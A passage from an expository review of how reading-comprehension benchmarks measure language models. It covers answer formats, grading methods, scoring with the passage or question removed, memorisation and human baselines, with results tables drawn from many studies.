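Qwen 2.5 72B agreed with people more closely when it graded without the passage (0.91) than with it (0.85). Bulian and colleagues also found that the passage slightly lowered the accuracy of the grader they trained, and they estimated that only 2 to 3% of their pairs required a close look at the passage. In one such pair, the question asked who Nikola Tesla thought would run the world, and the gold answer was "women". "Queen Bees" is also a valid answer, but only because the passage uses it as a metaphor for women. The main benefit of the passage is that a grader could in principle use it to notice a wrong gold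 answer. The Qwen test couldn't measure this benefit because the researchers had already removed the questions with wrong gold answers.

Switching to a model grader also means that new scores can't be compared directly with older ones. Published SQuAD and DROP scores are mostly EM and F1, and researchers can't convert them without the original replies. Ho and colleagues suggest using the grader only on replies that fail EM, which requires fewer grader calls and gave nearly the same results as grading every reply. A paper can then report the old EM beside the new score, although an EM from a model that writes sentences still isn't comparable with one from a model that copies spans.

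The human scores on these datasets also depend on wording. Bulian and colleagues regraded models' answers but not people's, so there is no comparable human score for Luke's 96.8%. Luke's EM score on SQuAD is more than seven points higher than people's, but some or all of that lead may come from matching the crowdworkers' choice of words.

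## The same questions asked in two formats

Some experiments regrade replies that a model has already given. Others keep the question and its gold answer but change the form of the reply, usually by removing the options from a multiple-choice question. Most experiments that change the format use exam questions without a passage, which test knowledge more than reading, so their results apply only partly to reading tests.

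### Choosing an answer and producing one

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing an answer and generating one as different tasks. Without options, a model writes its own reply to a question, and any correct answer counts. With options, the model only has to distinguish one correct answer from a few wrong ones, and it can use any difference between them, even one unrelated to the question.

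To find out how often such clues exist, they trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with ten options, it scored 41%, where chance is 10%. On MMLU, the older version with four options, it scored 39%, where chance is 25%. Corrected for lucky guesses, the scores are 34% on MMLU-Pro and 19% on MMLU, so the extra options made the test easier to exploit. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options, and a model can apparently learn to recognize them.

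The same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone without special training. The 41%, like RoBERTa's 47% on RACE without the passages, therefore measures the clues available rather than how much models normally use them.

Chandak and colleagues then tested how well multiple choice predicts whether a model can produce the answer. They used the hardest problems in MATH, which exist in both formats and have free-form answers that a program can check. The table shows how closely several ways of scoring Qwen2.5-7B agree with the program's verdicts. Scott's π measures this agreement and, like Cohen's kappa, is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

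| Scoring method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| The model picks one of the options | 0.26 |
| The model judges each option separately and must get all of them right | 0.43 |
| The option with the most probable text counts as the model's answer | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the free answer without seeing the gold answer | 0.72 |
| A small Qwen3 model compares the free answer with the gold answer | 0.97 |
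| DeepSeek-V3 compares the free answer with the gold answer | 0.98 |

In 85% of the cases where the multiple-choice result was misleading, the model had picked the right option for a problem it couldn't solve without options. Its free-form accuracy was about 52%. Together, these figures imply that it picked the right option for roughly 60% of the problems it couldn't solve, compared with the 25% expected from guessing at random among four options. One likely reason is that models often solve a multiple-choice problem before looking at the options, then try again or check the options one by one if their result isn't listed. Free-form questions provide no such sign that the first answer was wrong.

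Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, almost the same as the free-form score, but a π of only 0.43. The two methods gave credit for different problems, and the errors happened to cancel out in the total.

MATH answers are numbers and formulas. For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, people graded the free answers by hand. Recent models that compared each answer with the gold answer agreed with the human graders about as well as two people agreed with each other. Many of the questions made no sense without their options, so Chandak and colleagues kept only those that two annotators considered specific enough and thought had a single answer. This filter removed more than half of the questions.

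On the remaining questions, the format changed the ranking of 17 models. GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up when they had to write their own answers, while WizardLM 2 and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 dropped. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) also found that removing the options from this test lowered the average accuracy of 11 models from 66% to 51%, and the best model's accuracy from 91% to 77%.

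In a reading test, the passage usually contains or implies the answer, so a model needs the options less. Vague questions are still a problem, though. A RACE question about the best title for a passage has no single answer without the options. Removing them changes the question, so a lower score would not mean that the model had read less well.

### Novels, school exams and recordings

*NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) compares the two formats using whole novels as passages. Students of English literature wrote most of the 2,305 questions on 89 books they knew well. Each model answered the questions once by choosing from four options and once in its own words, with GPT-4 grading the free answers.

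| Model | Multiple choice | Free answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.8% | 46.9% | 24.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 71.1% | 53.7% | 17.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | 66.8% | 46.0% | 20.8 |
| InternLM2 20B | 49.2% | 32.4% | 16.8 |
| InternLM2 7B | 43.5% | 30.9% | 12.6 |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 changed places between the two formats, although their multiple-choice scores were too close to rank them. Their free-answer scores differed by almost seven points, well beyond the margin of error.

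Blind guessing explains only part of the difference between formats. If GPT-4 had guessed on every question it couldn't answer without options, it would have scored 60% with them, not 72%. The length of the books may explain some of the rest. The novels average more than 200,000 tokens, and Wang and colleagues cut off the ends of those that exceeded a model's limit, which was 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 and 200,000 for the Claude models. GPT-4 therefore had to answer more questions about chapters it never received, and options are especially useful for those. The same could happen with newer models on any text that exceeds their limit. GPT-4 may also have benefited from having written the wrong options, though people checked them.

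A newer experiment keeps multiple choice but makes elimination harder. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combines the options for several questions about one passage into a single list. The model matches five questions to 20 options for QuALITY, the test on long stories and articles, and four questions to 16 options for RACE. It can use each option only once. A wrong option for one question may be the right answer to another, so rejecting three implausible answers is no longer enough.

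| Model | QuALITY, own options | QuALITY, pooled | RACE, own options | RACE, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 96.3% | 92.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 88.2% | 75.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 58.3% | 88.2% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 89.5% | 63.7% |

Eltahir and colleagues call the loss the "elimination credit", meaning the points a model had gained by ruling out a question's own wrong options. To test whether the longer list caused the loss, they replaced the wrong options with correct answers to questions about other articles. With this equally long list, every model scored at least as well as with four options.

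In a screening by three language models, 7.5% of the QuALITY questions had a second acceptable answer in the pool. Ambiguous questions could therefore account for all of the 3.2 points that Gemini 3.8 Flash lost, but not for the 24 points that Qwen2.5-7B lost.

The ranking of the 11 models changed little on QuALITY (a rank correlation of 0.97) and somewhat more on RACE (0.87). With ordinary options, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on RACE than four other models, but with pooled options it scored the lowest of all. Its score fell by 26 points, a large drop even for a test of only 380 questions, where small differences are unreliable.

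The format also affects how often a model answers questions whose correct answer is missing. Eltahir and colleagues deleted the correct answers to two of the five questions in each QuALITY group and told the models to write "none" where the answer was missing. Qwen3-32B still answered 99% of the unanswerable questions. When each question had its own options again, with "none of these" printed among them, it answered 52% of them. Printing the option also made most models abstain on more of the answerable questions. As with SQuAD 2.0, an abstention score depends partly on how the test lets models abstain.

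Options can also lead a model to a wrong answer. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), which uses long recordings instead of passages, gave five commercial models the same questions with and without options. In 19% of cases a model was right only with options, and in 6% it was right only without them. In another 39% the free answer earned partial credit, and in the rest both answers were right or both were wrong. On one question that asked for a summary, all five models answered correctly in their own words, but four chose a wrong, more dramatic answer when given options.

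### News questions and patient cases

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much the format matters. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen, et al., 2026) tested six chatbots on multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC News stories in six languages. The chatbots had web search but no passage. They also answered one day's 150 questions without the options, which gave 850 pairs of answers because one chatbot answered only 100. Accuracy was 86.9% with five options and 70.2% to 71.1% without, depending on which of three models graded the free-form answers. Blind guesses among five options on the questions the chatbots got wrong in free form would have raised the free-form score by only about six points.

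GPT-4o mini, the weakest chatbot, lost 22 points without options and Gemini 3 Pro lost 11, but the ranking was the same in both formats and with every grader. Either format is therefore enough to identify the best chatbot. However, a user who types an ordinary question will see errors about twice as often as the multiple-choice scores suggest.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven AI systems on difficult patient cases, mostly in orthopaedics. Each case has a description of a sentence or more, usually with an X-ray or scan, so the system has to interpret evidence it receives, as in a reading test. Six cases appear in both formats, which gives 42 pairs of verdicts. Sixteen of the 42 changed with the format:

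| Case | Passed with options | Passed in own words | Passed only with options | Passed only in own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn cervical spine | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Pelvic injury | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Failed knee repair | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Hip fracture | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Several leg injuries | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Deformity in both legs | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 | 0 |
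| All | 8 of 42 | 12 of 42 | 6 | 10 |

In the pelvic case, a 33-year-old man has been in a road accident, and the question is what to do next. The options are surgery from the front, from the back, or both, and the correct answer is the front. ChatGPT chose the correct option but failed when it had to write its own plan. DeepSeek wrote an acceptable plan but chose surgery from both sides when given the options.

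A system may change its answer when asked the same thing twice, so a confidence interval that excludes zero doesn't show that the effect of format is real, though Sharma and colleagues conclude that it does. They saw such changes in several cases but did not repeat the runs, so nobody knows how many of the 16 changes would have occurred without a change of format. At least one of the 42 free answers is missing because an X-ray failed to upload to Perplexity.

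The grading standards also differed. When a system was given options, it had to choose correctly and give sound reasons. When it answered in its own words, it passed if a doctor could act on the answer and give acceptable care. A free answer could therefore pass by mentioning every reasonable plan, which may be why more answers passed without options in this study, while scores fell without them in the others.

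The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because one reports rankings and the other reports single verdicts. A 16-point drop in accuracy means that at least 16% of the verdicts in the news study changed, or about 136 of the 850. Most changed in the same direction for every chatbot, so the ranking stayed the same. The chatbots' overall scores were also far apart, ranging from 69% to 96% on the full two weeks of multiple-choice questions. But the top three were within two points of each other, and their order might not hold on another day's questions.

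The type of question also matters. A news question asks for one fact, such as the city that hosted a round of peace talks, and is just as clear without options. "What should be the next step?" has several defensible answers until the options exclude some of them. In the news study, a language model wrote wrong options that were near misses, such as a slightly different figure or a quotation with the wrong speaker. Several wrong options in *ClinEdge* were treatments that AI systems had proposed in free answers, so they were likely to mislead the same systems again.

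A reading test with look-up questions resembles the news study, so models should rank in the same order in either format if their scores are far enough apart. Questions about motives or the main idea are closer to the clinical ones. In the RACE story about Alice, "She had no money" is a wrong option that careless readers would also write if they were given no options, so including it may not help a weak model much.

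### Scoring the letter or the text of an option

Even when the options stay, there are two ways to read off a model's choice. In letter scoring, the prompt contains the question and all the lettered options, and the model's answer is the letter to which it gives the highest probability. In text scoring, the prompt contains only the question. For each option oᵢ, a program calculates how probable the model finds its text and divides by its length nᵢ in tokens, so that short options have no advantage:

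answer = the oᵢ with the highest log p(oᵢ | question) ÷ nᵢ

Researchers often call this second method cloze scoring, even when the question has no blank. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the two methods on 22 language models and eight tests. These are average accuracies for half of the tests:

| Test | What it asks for | Letter | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answers to academic exam questions | 63.6% | 40.1% |
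| OpenBookQA | Answers to science questions | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| PIQA | The sensible way to do an everyday task | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| HellaSwag | The most plausible next event | 34.4% | 70.8% |

A question such as "Which of the following is a renewable energy source?" requires comparing the options, which a model can't do if it sees only one at a time. HellaSwag tests predicting what happens next, which language models learn to do in training. When the same models answered with letters, they scored only nine points above chance on HellaSwag. Worked examples in the prompt reduced the gaps but often didn't close them.

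Lee and colleagues also tried to pick the better method for each question. They first trained a classifier on labels based on grammar, which assigned a question to text scoring only if an option could complete it as a sentence. Following the classifier's choices was usually less accurate than using one method throughout, by an average of 17 points on OpenBookQA. A classifier trained on the models' own results did much better, raising average accuracy by 5.7 to 7.4 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to.

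These gains may not reflect hidden ability, because the classifier also receives the position of the correct answer. Suppose a model always answers A in letter scoring on a test with two options. The classifier could learn to use letter scoring whenever A is correct, and the model would get all of those questions right. If it scored 53% with text scoring on the questions where B is correct, its total would be about 76%, even though 53% is barely above chance. One small model rose from 53% to 81% on WinoGrande, which has two options per question. Lee and colleagues don't report a test without the answer's position.

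The answer letters themselves can lower a model's score. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a small Gemma model read case descriptions and judged how urgently patients needed care. It scored 71.7% when it answered in its own words but 55.0% when it answered with a letter, often choosing B when the answer was C. Shuffling which letter stood for which level of urgency raised its letter-format score to 69.8%. Shuffling made little difference to two other models.

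None of Lee and colleagues' eight tests has reading passages, though HellaSwag gives a little context. RACE does have passages, and developers can score it either way, but text scoring would work poorly for some of its questions. For example, "Which of the following is not true?" has no sensible continuation. Developers who publish a score on a multiple-choice reading test should therefore state which method they used, because switching methods can change the score by more than the gap between a weak model and a good one.

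### Training on several formats

Early reading models, such as the span models and NAQANet, had their answer formats built in. In *UnifiedQA*, Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) argued that answering questions in different formats takes largely the same skills. They trained one model, based on Google's T5, on eight datasets, most of them with passages, that covered span, free-form, multiple-choice and yes/no answers. The input was always plain text, with the question first, then any options and passage. The model had to infer the answer format from the question.

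UnifiedQA averaged 60.7 on 12 test sets it had not been trained on. The best of four similar models, each trained on a single format, averaged 45.8. Most of this lead came from answering in the right format. The model trained only on yes/no questions scored 0.6 on NewsQA, where answers are spans, and the one trained only on multiple choice scored 2.6 on a set of yes/no questions. Choosing the best single-format model for each test set gives an average of 62.6, slightly above UnifiedQA's.

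Leaving one dataset at a time out of training had a similar effect. When UnifiedQA was trained without BoolQ, its only source of yes/no questions, its score on BoolQ fell from 90.2 to 8.3. Always answering "yes" would score about 62, so the model can't have been answering yes or no most of the time. Its scores on the other datasets hardly changed, so it could still read the passages, and the 82-point drop came mostly from not having learned what kind of answer to give.

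A smaller experiment in the same study gives better evidence of a shared skill. Khashabi and colleagues trained a small T5 model on RACE, then added SQuAD 1.1 to the training data. Accuracy rose from 55.8% to 59.1% on RACE and from 62.5% to 69.4% on MCTest. SQuAD has no answer options, so these gains can't come from extra practice at choosing among them. The researchers reported results for whichever added dataset helped most, which exaggerates the benefit, and the MCTest gain amounts to about 22 questions. The RACE gain is more reliable because it was measured on about 4,000 questions.

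Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, returned to the idea with newer models, but without passages. They took questions from six exam-style tests and used four models to screen out those that depended on their answer options. Language models then rewrote each of the remaining 11,842 questions as multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open question, with three wordings per format. They counted a question as solved in a format if the model being tested got at least two of the three wordings right.

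The researchers trained several versions of GLM4-9B on the questions. They trained one on every training question in all four formats, and another on a random 30% of the questions in all four formats and the rest only as multiple choice. A third received the same amount of training as the second, but only on multiple-choice questions, to separate the effect of format variety from that of extra training.

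| Training | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill-in-the-blank | Open question | Solved in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| All questions in four formats | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 19.6% |
| 30% in four formats | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% | 17.0% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% | 12.1% |

Extra multiple-choice practice raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points but did not increase the share of questions solved in all four formats. A developer who saw only the multiple-choice scores would think it was the best training. Choosing the 30% by how much the untrained model's results varied between formats gave 17.8%, compared with 17.0% for random selection, but random selection did slightly better with Llama 3.1 8B.

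A model that guesses on true/false questions gets at least two of three wordings right half the time, so the true/false column starts from 50%. The open and fill-in-the-blank formats are much harder to guess. Of the questions that GLM4-9B could solve as fill-in-the-blank, it solved about 49% in all four formats before training and 60% after full training, so its answers became more consistent across formats.

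Part of this may come from practice with the formats. On BIG-Bench Hard, an outside set of reasoning tasks, full training raised GLM4-9B's scores by only 0.9 points on multiple choice, 1.2 on open questions and 0.1 on true/false. If training had greatly improved the model's understanding, these gains should have been larger. Learning to reply properly in each format is still useful, because otherwise a model's scores will understate its ability.

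Success in all four formats is still better evidence than success in one, since a clue in the options can't help with an open question and a lucky guess of "true" can't fill in a blank. But it doesn't rule out memorization, because a model that has memorized a fact can give it as a letter, a word or a sentence. That is a legitimate way to answer in a test without passages, but not in a reading test. A version of this experiment for reading would have to change the passage as well as the format, for instance by changing the year of a battle, and check whether all four answers change to match.

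## Scores with the passage or the question removed, and what they imply about understanding

If a test measures reading, a model should fail when it has no passage to read or no question to answer. Researchers have tried this with most answer formats, and the results differ widely. RoBERTa could often pick the right option on RACE without the passage. Dua and colleagues trained a question-only version of QANet on DROP, and its F1 was only 8.6. On ELI5, one system's answers scored about the same when it wrote them from irrelevant documents.

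### Removing the question or the passage

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained existing neural networks on altered copies of five datasets. To remove the question, they paired each passage and answer with a random question. To remove the passage, they replaced it with random words and scattered the possible answers among them, so the network could still choose one. The table gives EM for SQuAD and accuracy for the others. The last column gives the higher of the two altered-data scores as a share of the score on the original data, after subtracting the chance level from both.

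| Dataset | Format | Full item | Question only | Passage only | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Span | 70.7% | 0.6% | 10.9% | 14% |
| CNN | Cloze, coded names | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% | 46% |
| Who-did-What | Cloze, real names | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% | 61% |
| Children's Book Test, names | Cloze | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% | 63% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | Cloze | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% | 72% |

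Kaushik and Lipton attribute SQuAD's very low question-only score, 0.6%, to its format, since a network that answers by marking a start and an end in a passage can't do so without a real passage. The score therefore partly reflects a limit on what the network could output, as does the question-only score on DROP.

On CNN, the passage-only score is only five points above the 33.2% that Hermann and colleagues got by always choosing the most frequent entity, so the network may have learned little more than to do the same. Who-did-What leaves out some questions to make this strategy less effective, but the passage-only network still answered half of the remaining questions correctly. Who-did-What uses real names, and Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the network had memorised facts about particular people. CNN prevents this by replacing names with codes.

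A weaker network did slightly better on verb and preposition questions in the Children's Book Test without the passage than with it. On name questions, it scored 22.8% with only the last of the passage's 20 sentences and 22.6% with all of them. Kaushik and Lipton take this as a sign that the test doesn't need such long passages. But the stronger network in the table scored 74.9% on name questions with the passage, 24 points more than without it, so the weaker one was probably bad at using long passages.

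### Shortening the question

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, trained networks normally on 12 datasets, then tested them with only the first one, two or four words of each question. For example, the word "When" is enough to answer a SQuAD question about when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system, because the passage contains only one date, November 2014.

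They also looked for the passage sentence that shares the most words with the question. It contained the answer to 76% of SQuAD questions, 46% of NewsQA questions and 23% of RACE questions. A question counted as "hard" if the network scored nothing on its first two words and the answer lay outside that sentence. These are the results for seven of the datasets:

| Dataset | Format and score | Chance | Whole question | First word | Hard questions |
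|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Span, F1 | – | 77.2 | 14.9 | 45.2 |
| NewsQA | Span, F1 | – | 56.4 | 23.8 | 40.9 |
| NarrativeQA, summaries | Free-form, ROUGE-L | – | 43.7 | 8.5 | 39.6 |
| MS MARCO | Free-form, ROUGE-L | – | 36.4 | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| RACE | Multiple choice, accuracy | 25% | 42.7% | 36.4% | 23.5% |
| MCTest | Multiple choice, accuracy | 25% | 34.3% | 34.9% | 4.3% |
| MCScript, on everyday activities | Multiple choice, accuracy | 50% | 75.5% | 70.9% | 28.7% |

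When the question was cut to one word, the network kept about a fifth of its score on SQuAD and NarrativeQA, but it kept 64% of its lead over chance on RACE and 82% on MCScript. Sugawara and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often share fewer words with the passage than the right one does, so the network can choose without the rest of the question. The MCTest result is less informative because the network had hardly learned the task. It scored 34.3% with the full input, while a word-counting program from 2013 had scored at least 56.7%.

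Scores on the hard questions are also easy to misinterpret. On MCTest the network got 4.3% of them right, far below what random guessing would get. The filter had removed every question the network could answer from two words. Because the network seldom changed its answer when given the rest, this removed most of the questions it would have got right. Sugawara and colleagues don't recommend using the hard questions as a new test, since the filter may introduce its own biases.

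They then read 720 questions, 30 easy and 30 hard from each dataset. Among the valid hard questions, 77% of RACE's and 73% of MCTest's required more than one sentence, compared with 17% of SQuAD's. A third of RACE's, but none of SQuAD's, required a view of the whole passage or its author. These groups are small, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. The multiple-choice questions thus demanded more from a careful reader, but the networks could answer them with less of the question because they could also find the answer by comparing the options with the passage.

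### Scrambling the passage

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, turned this into a general method. They listed 12 skills, such as using word order or resolving pronouns, and for each skill removed the information it depends on. If a model answers a question correctly both before and after the removal, the question doesn't require that skill. A failure after the removal doesn't show that the skill is required, because a better model might have succeeded.

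They applied this to BERT on five span datasets and five multiple-choice ones. They trained it on intact text and tested it on the altered versions, except in the row with codes, where they both trained and tested it on coded text. A code such as "noun17" shows a word's grammatical class and where else the word occurs, but not what it means.

| Change | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | HotpotQA (F1) | MCTest (accuracy) | RACE (accuracy) |
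|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 63.6 | 87.8% | 68.8% |
| "The", "of" and other function words deleted from the passage | 80.7 | 56.2 | 80.3% | 62.0% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 43.1 | 70.6% | 59.7% |
| All words of the passage shuffled | 35.9 | 23.6 | 47.2% | 51.7% |
| Codes in place of words | 61.2 | 16.8 | 25.3% | 26.1% |
| Question deleted | 12.0 | 10.0 | 61.6% | about 55% |
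| Passage deleted | – | – | 32.5% | 41.0% |

Without the question, BERT lost nearly all of its score on SQuAD but still chose the right answer for 61.6% of MCTest items. When codes replaced the words, so that BERT could not know what any of them meant, it kept two-thirds of its SQuAD score but fell to chance on both multiple-choice tests, MCTest and RACE. A SQuAD question usually repeats enough of the passage's wording for a model to match the patterns, whereas the options in MCTest and RACE often use different words. Matching therefore works on SQuAD but not on the multiple-choice tests, which are easier to answer without the text. Replacing words with codes hurts BERT much more on HotpotQA than on SQuAD, mainly because HotpotQA adds irrelevant paragraphs. Without those, BERT scored 56.4 on the coded text.

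When Sugawara and colleagues shuffled all the words of the passage, scores fell by an average of 56% on the span datasets and 21% on the multiple-choice ones. Guessing accounts for part of this difference, since a multiple-choice score can't easily fall below chance. If the chance level is subtracted, the average multiple-choice loss rises to about 37%. On MCTest, BERT then keeps 35% of its score, slightly less than the 39% it keeps on SQuAD.

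BERT also answered scrambled questions that people could not. One RACE passage describes Chris Ulmer, a teacher who begins class by calling up each pupil for praise and a high-five. With every word out of order, BERT still chose "He praises his students one by one". In a sample of 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly on intact text, people could find grounds for an answer to 30% after the shuffle, while BERT got 75% right. A correct answer to such a question is therefore no evidence that BERT used word order, though it may still do so in normal text.

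### Answering from memory

In 2018, a span model without the passage had nothing useful to copy, but a current language model can still answer "Chicago Bears" if it learned the fact in training. Dzendzik and colleagues found that 23 of the 60 datasets in their survey take passages from Wikipedia, which developers also use to train language models, and they advise makers of new datasets to use other sources.

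Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, gave models two sets of Wikipedia questions that require several facts, with and without the passages. These are their EM scores:

| Model | HotpotQA, with passages | HotpotQA, without | 2WikiMultiHopQA, with passages | 2WikiMultiHopQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 41% | 72% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71% | 39% | 72% | 33% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60% | 37% | 60% | 23% |
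| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 26% | 49% | 24% |

GPT-4o kept 59% of its HotpotQA score when the passages were removed. Fang and colleagues take such results as strong evidence that the models had memorised parts of the datasets. A model could also have learned the facts from Wikipedia itself, or guessed well on comparison questions, which often name both possible answers. The cause matters little for judging reading comprehension, because in each case the model answered without the text.

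A good score without the passage doesn't show how the model answers when it has the passage. Fang and colleagues therefore kept the passages and changed the questions to contradict the originals. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the contradictory HotpotQA questions, and GPT-4o to 18%. Fang and colleagues also rewrote the decisive part of the passage so that an answer from memory would be wrong, in one case replacing Dubai with Mars. DeepSeek-V3's score on HotpotQA fell by 30%. Scores fell less when the replacement answer was random than when it was chosen to clash with what models know, which suggests that memory caused part of the drop. The strangeness of the new text, or traces of the old fact elsewhere in a long passage, may also have contributed.

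*MemoReason* avoids such traces by replacing every name, date and number in a Wikipedia text with an invented one. Its 1,200 questions cover 100 articles on famous topics, each with ten fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers change with the names and numbers, all nine models did worse on the invented text. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, lost 7.0 points on these questions and the same number on questions that only require finding a stated fact. But when models failed on an invented text, they rarely gave the answer from the real one. GPT-OSS-20B also lost 3.3 points on reasoning questions with the same answer in both versions, where recalling the real answer would have helped. Familiar names seem to make a text easier for a model to work with, even when it doesn't output a memorized answer.

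Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found a stronger effect. When models had to combine their stored knowledge with a new premise that contradicted it, they often used only the stored knowledge. The two results are compatible because a model has no stored facts about an invented name, while a false statement about a real name prompts it to recall the true fact. A test with invented names can therefore miss this reliance on stored knowledge, which appears when a document contradicts something the model has learned, for example by giving an updated law or a corrected date.

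Memory also matters more as models grow. *NanoKnow* (2026) tests small language models whose training text is public, so anyone can check whether an answer was in it. In its SQuAD results, access to a passage made the smallest models 4.4 times as accurate and the largest 2.6 times. Without a passage, then, the smallest models kept roughly 23% of their accuracy and the largest 38%. Even with a passage, the models did better on questions whose answers were in their training text. This is consistent with the lower scores on invented text in *MemoReason*, though those questions may simply be about better-known subjects.

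For novels, the risk depends on the book and the model. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most books. Llama 3.1 70B, however, could reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from its opening words. A model doesn't need the exact wording to answer a question about the plot, and summaries of famous novels are easy to find online, so an old classic may be a poor test of reading comprehension even for a model that can't recite it.

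### What "above human" means

Human scores are hard to compare across formats because they depend heavily on how researchers mark the answers. Dzendzik and colleagues report human scores of 95.3% accuracy on MCTest, 69.4 token F1 on NewsQA and 19.7 BLEU-4 on NarrativeQA. Because the metrics differ, these scores don't show that people understand MCTest's children's stories five times as well as NarrativeQA's plot summaries.

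| Dataset | Human score | What a model with a higher score has done |
|---|---|---|
| MCTest | 95.3% accuracy | Chosen the right option more often |
| NewsQA | 69.4 F1 | Matched the words that crowdworkers highlighted more closely |
| NarrativeQA | 19.7 BLEU-4 | Shared more short word sequences with the gold answers |

The NewsQA score is low partly because its answers are long and people highlight different amounts of text. People scored only 46.5% EM on it. The NarrativeQA score is low because BLEU-4 is poorly suited to short answers. People scored 57.0 on ROUGE-L.

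Human scores can differ a great deal even on one dataset with one measure. *NewsQA* cites a human F1 of 90.5 on SQuAD, which came from comparing crowdworkers' answers with each other. It also reports an F1 of 80.7, which came from comparing four English speakers' answers to 1,000 of the questions with those of a second group of crowdworkers. The best published model at the time had an F1 of 77.8, about 13 points below the first human score and three below the second.

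A model can beat the lower human score and still be a very poor reader. When Sugawara and colleagues trained BERT on SQuAD passages with the words of each sentence in random order, it reached an F1 of 82.4 on other scrambled passages. This is 1.7 points above the human score reported in *NewsQA*, for people who read the sentences in order.

Human scores also depend on who took the test. RACE has separate scores for crowdworkers and for the researchers who made the dataset. For MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the "human performance" of 60% is the pass mark. Dzendzik and colleagues count a dataset as solved once a system exceeds its human score, so "solved" for MedQA means only that a system would pass the exam.

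### Starting from what a reader should know

*To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020) argues that better formats and harder questions can't fix reading comprehension tests. A reading test is useful if it predicts whether a system can do a job, such as comparing a client's story with the law. The job requires certain information from the text, whether that information is easy or hard to extract. Yet designers mostly look for difficult questions, which Dunietz and colleagues compare to training as a sprinter by copying whatever exercises look hard in the gym.

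Their main complaint is that the questions leave out what people find obvious, which may be exactly what a system doesn't know. Crowdworkers write questions that people find interesting, exam writers skip what every pupil knows, and search-engine users ask about only a small part of any page. The answer format restricts the content further, since a span can't name an event that the text only implies, and multiple-choice options give hints.

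Dunietz and colleagues would first write down what any reader of a given kind of text should know afterwards. For stories, they propose four groups of questions, based on psychological research into what people keep track of:

- **Space:** where everyone and everything is throughout the story.
- **Time:** what happens, and in what order.
- **Causes:** how one event physically leads to another.
- **Motives:** how beliefs, wishes and feelings lead people to act.

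In their example, a dog called Rover runs out of the door while it is raining, barks when he feels the rain, and runs back inside. A reader should know that Rover ends up in the house and that it is still raining. The reader should also be able to explain why he went in rather than staying outside: things outside get rained on, and most dogs would prefer to stay dry. The story states almost none of this.

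One test used two stories from RACE and 201 new multiple-choice questions, each with at least one partner that asked for the same information in other words. XLNet, a language model that scored 81.75% on RACE itself, got 37% of the new questions right, while guessing would get 15% and people got 96%. It answered all versions of a question correctly in 20% of cases, compared with 93% for people. If its answers to two versions had been unrelated, both would have been right about 14% of the time, so XLNet was only slightly more consistent than if it had treated them as separate questions.

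The drop from 82% to 37% may come partly from harder answer options rather than from the content alone. Most questions had more than four options, and the wrong ones used words from the passage and small changes to the right answer. Such options could have lowered XLNet's score on ordinary RACE questions too. Results from two stories and one 2019 model also can't establish how current systems would do. The argument about obvious facts doesn't depend on this experiment, though, and a developer could easily repeat it with a newer model.

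### Errors and skills

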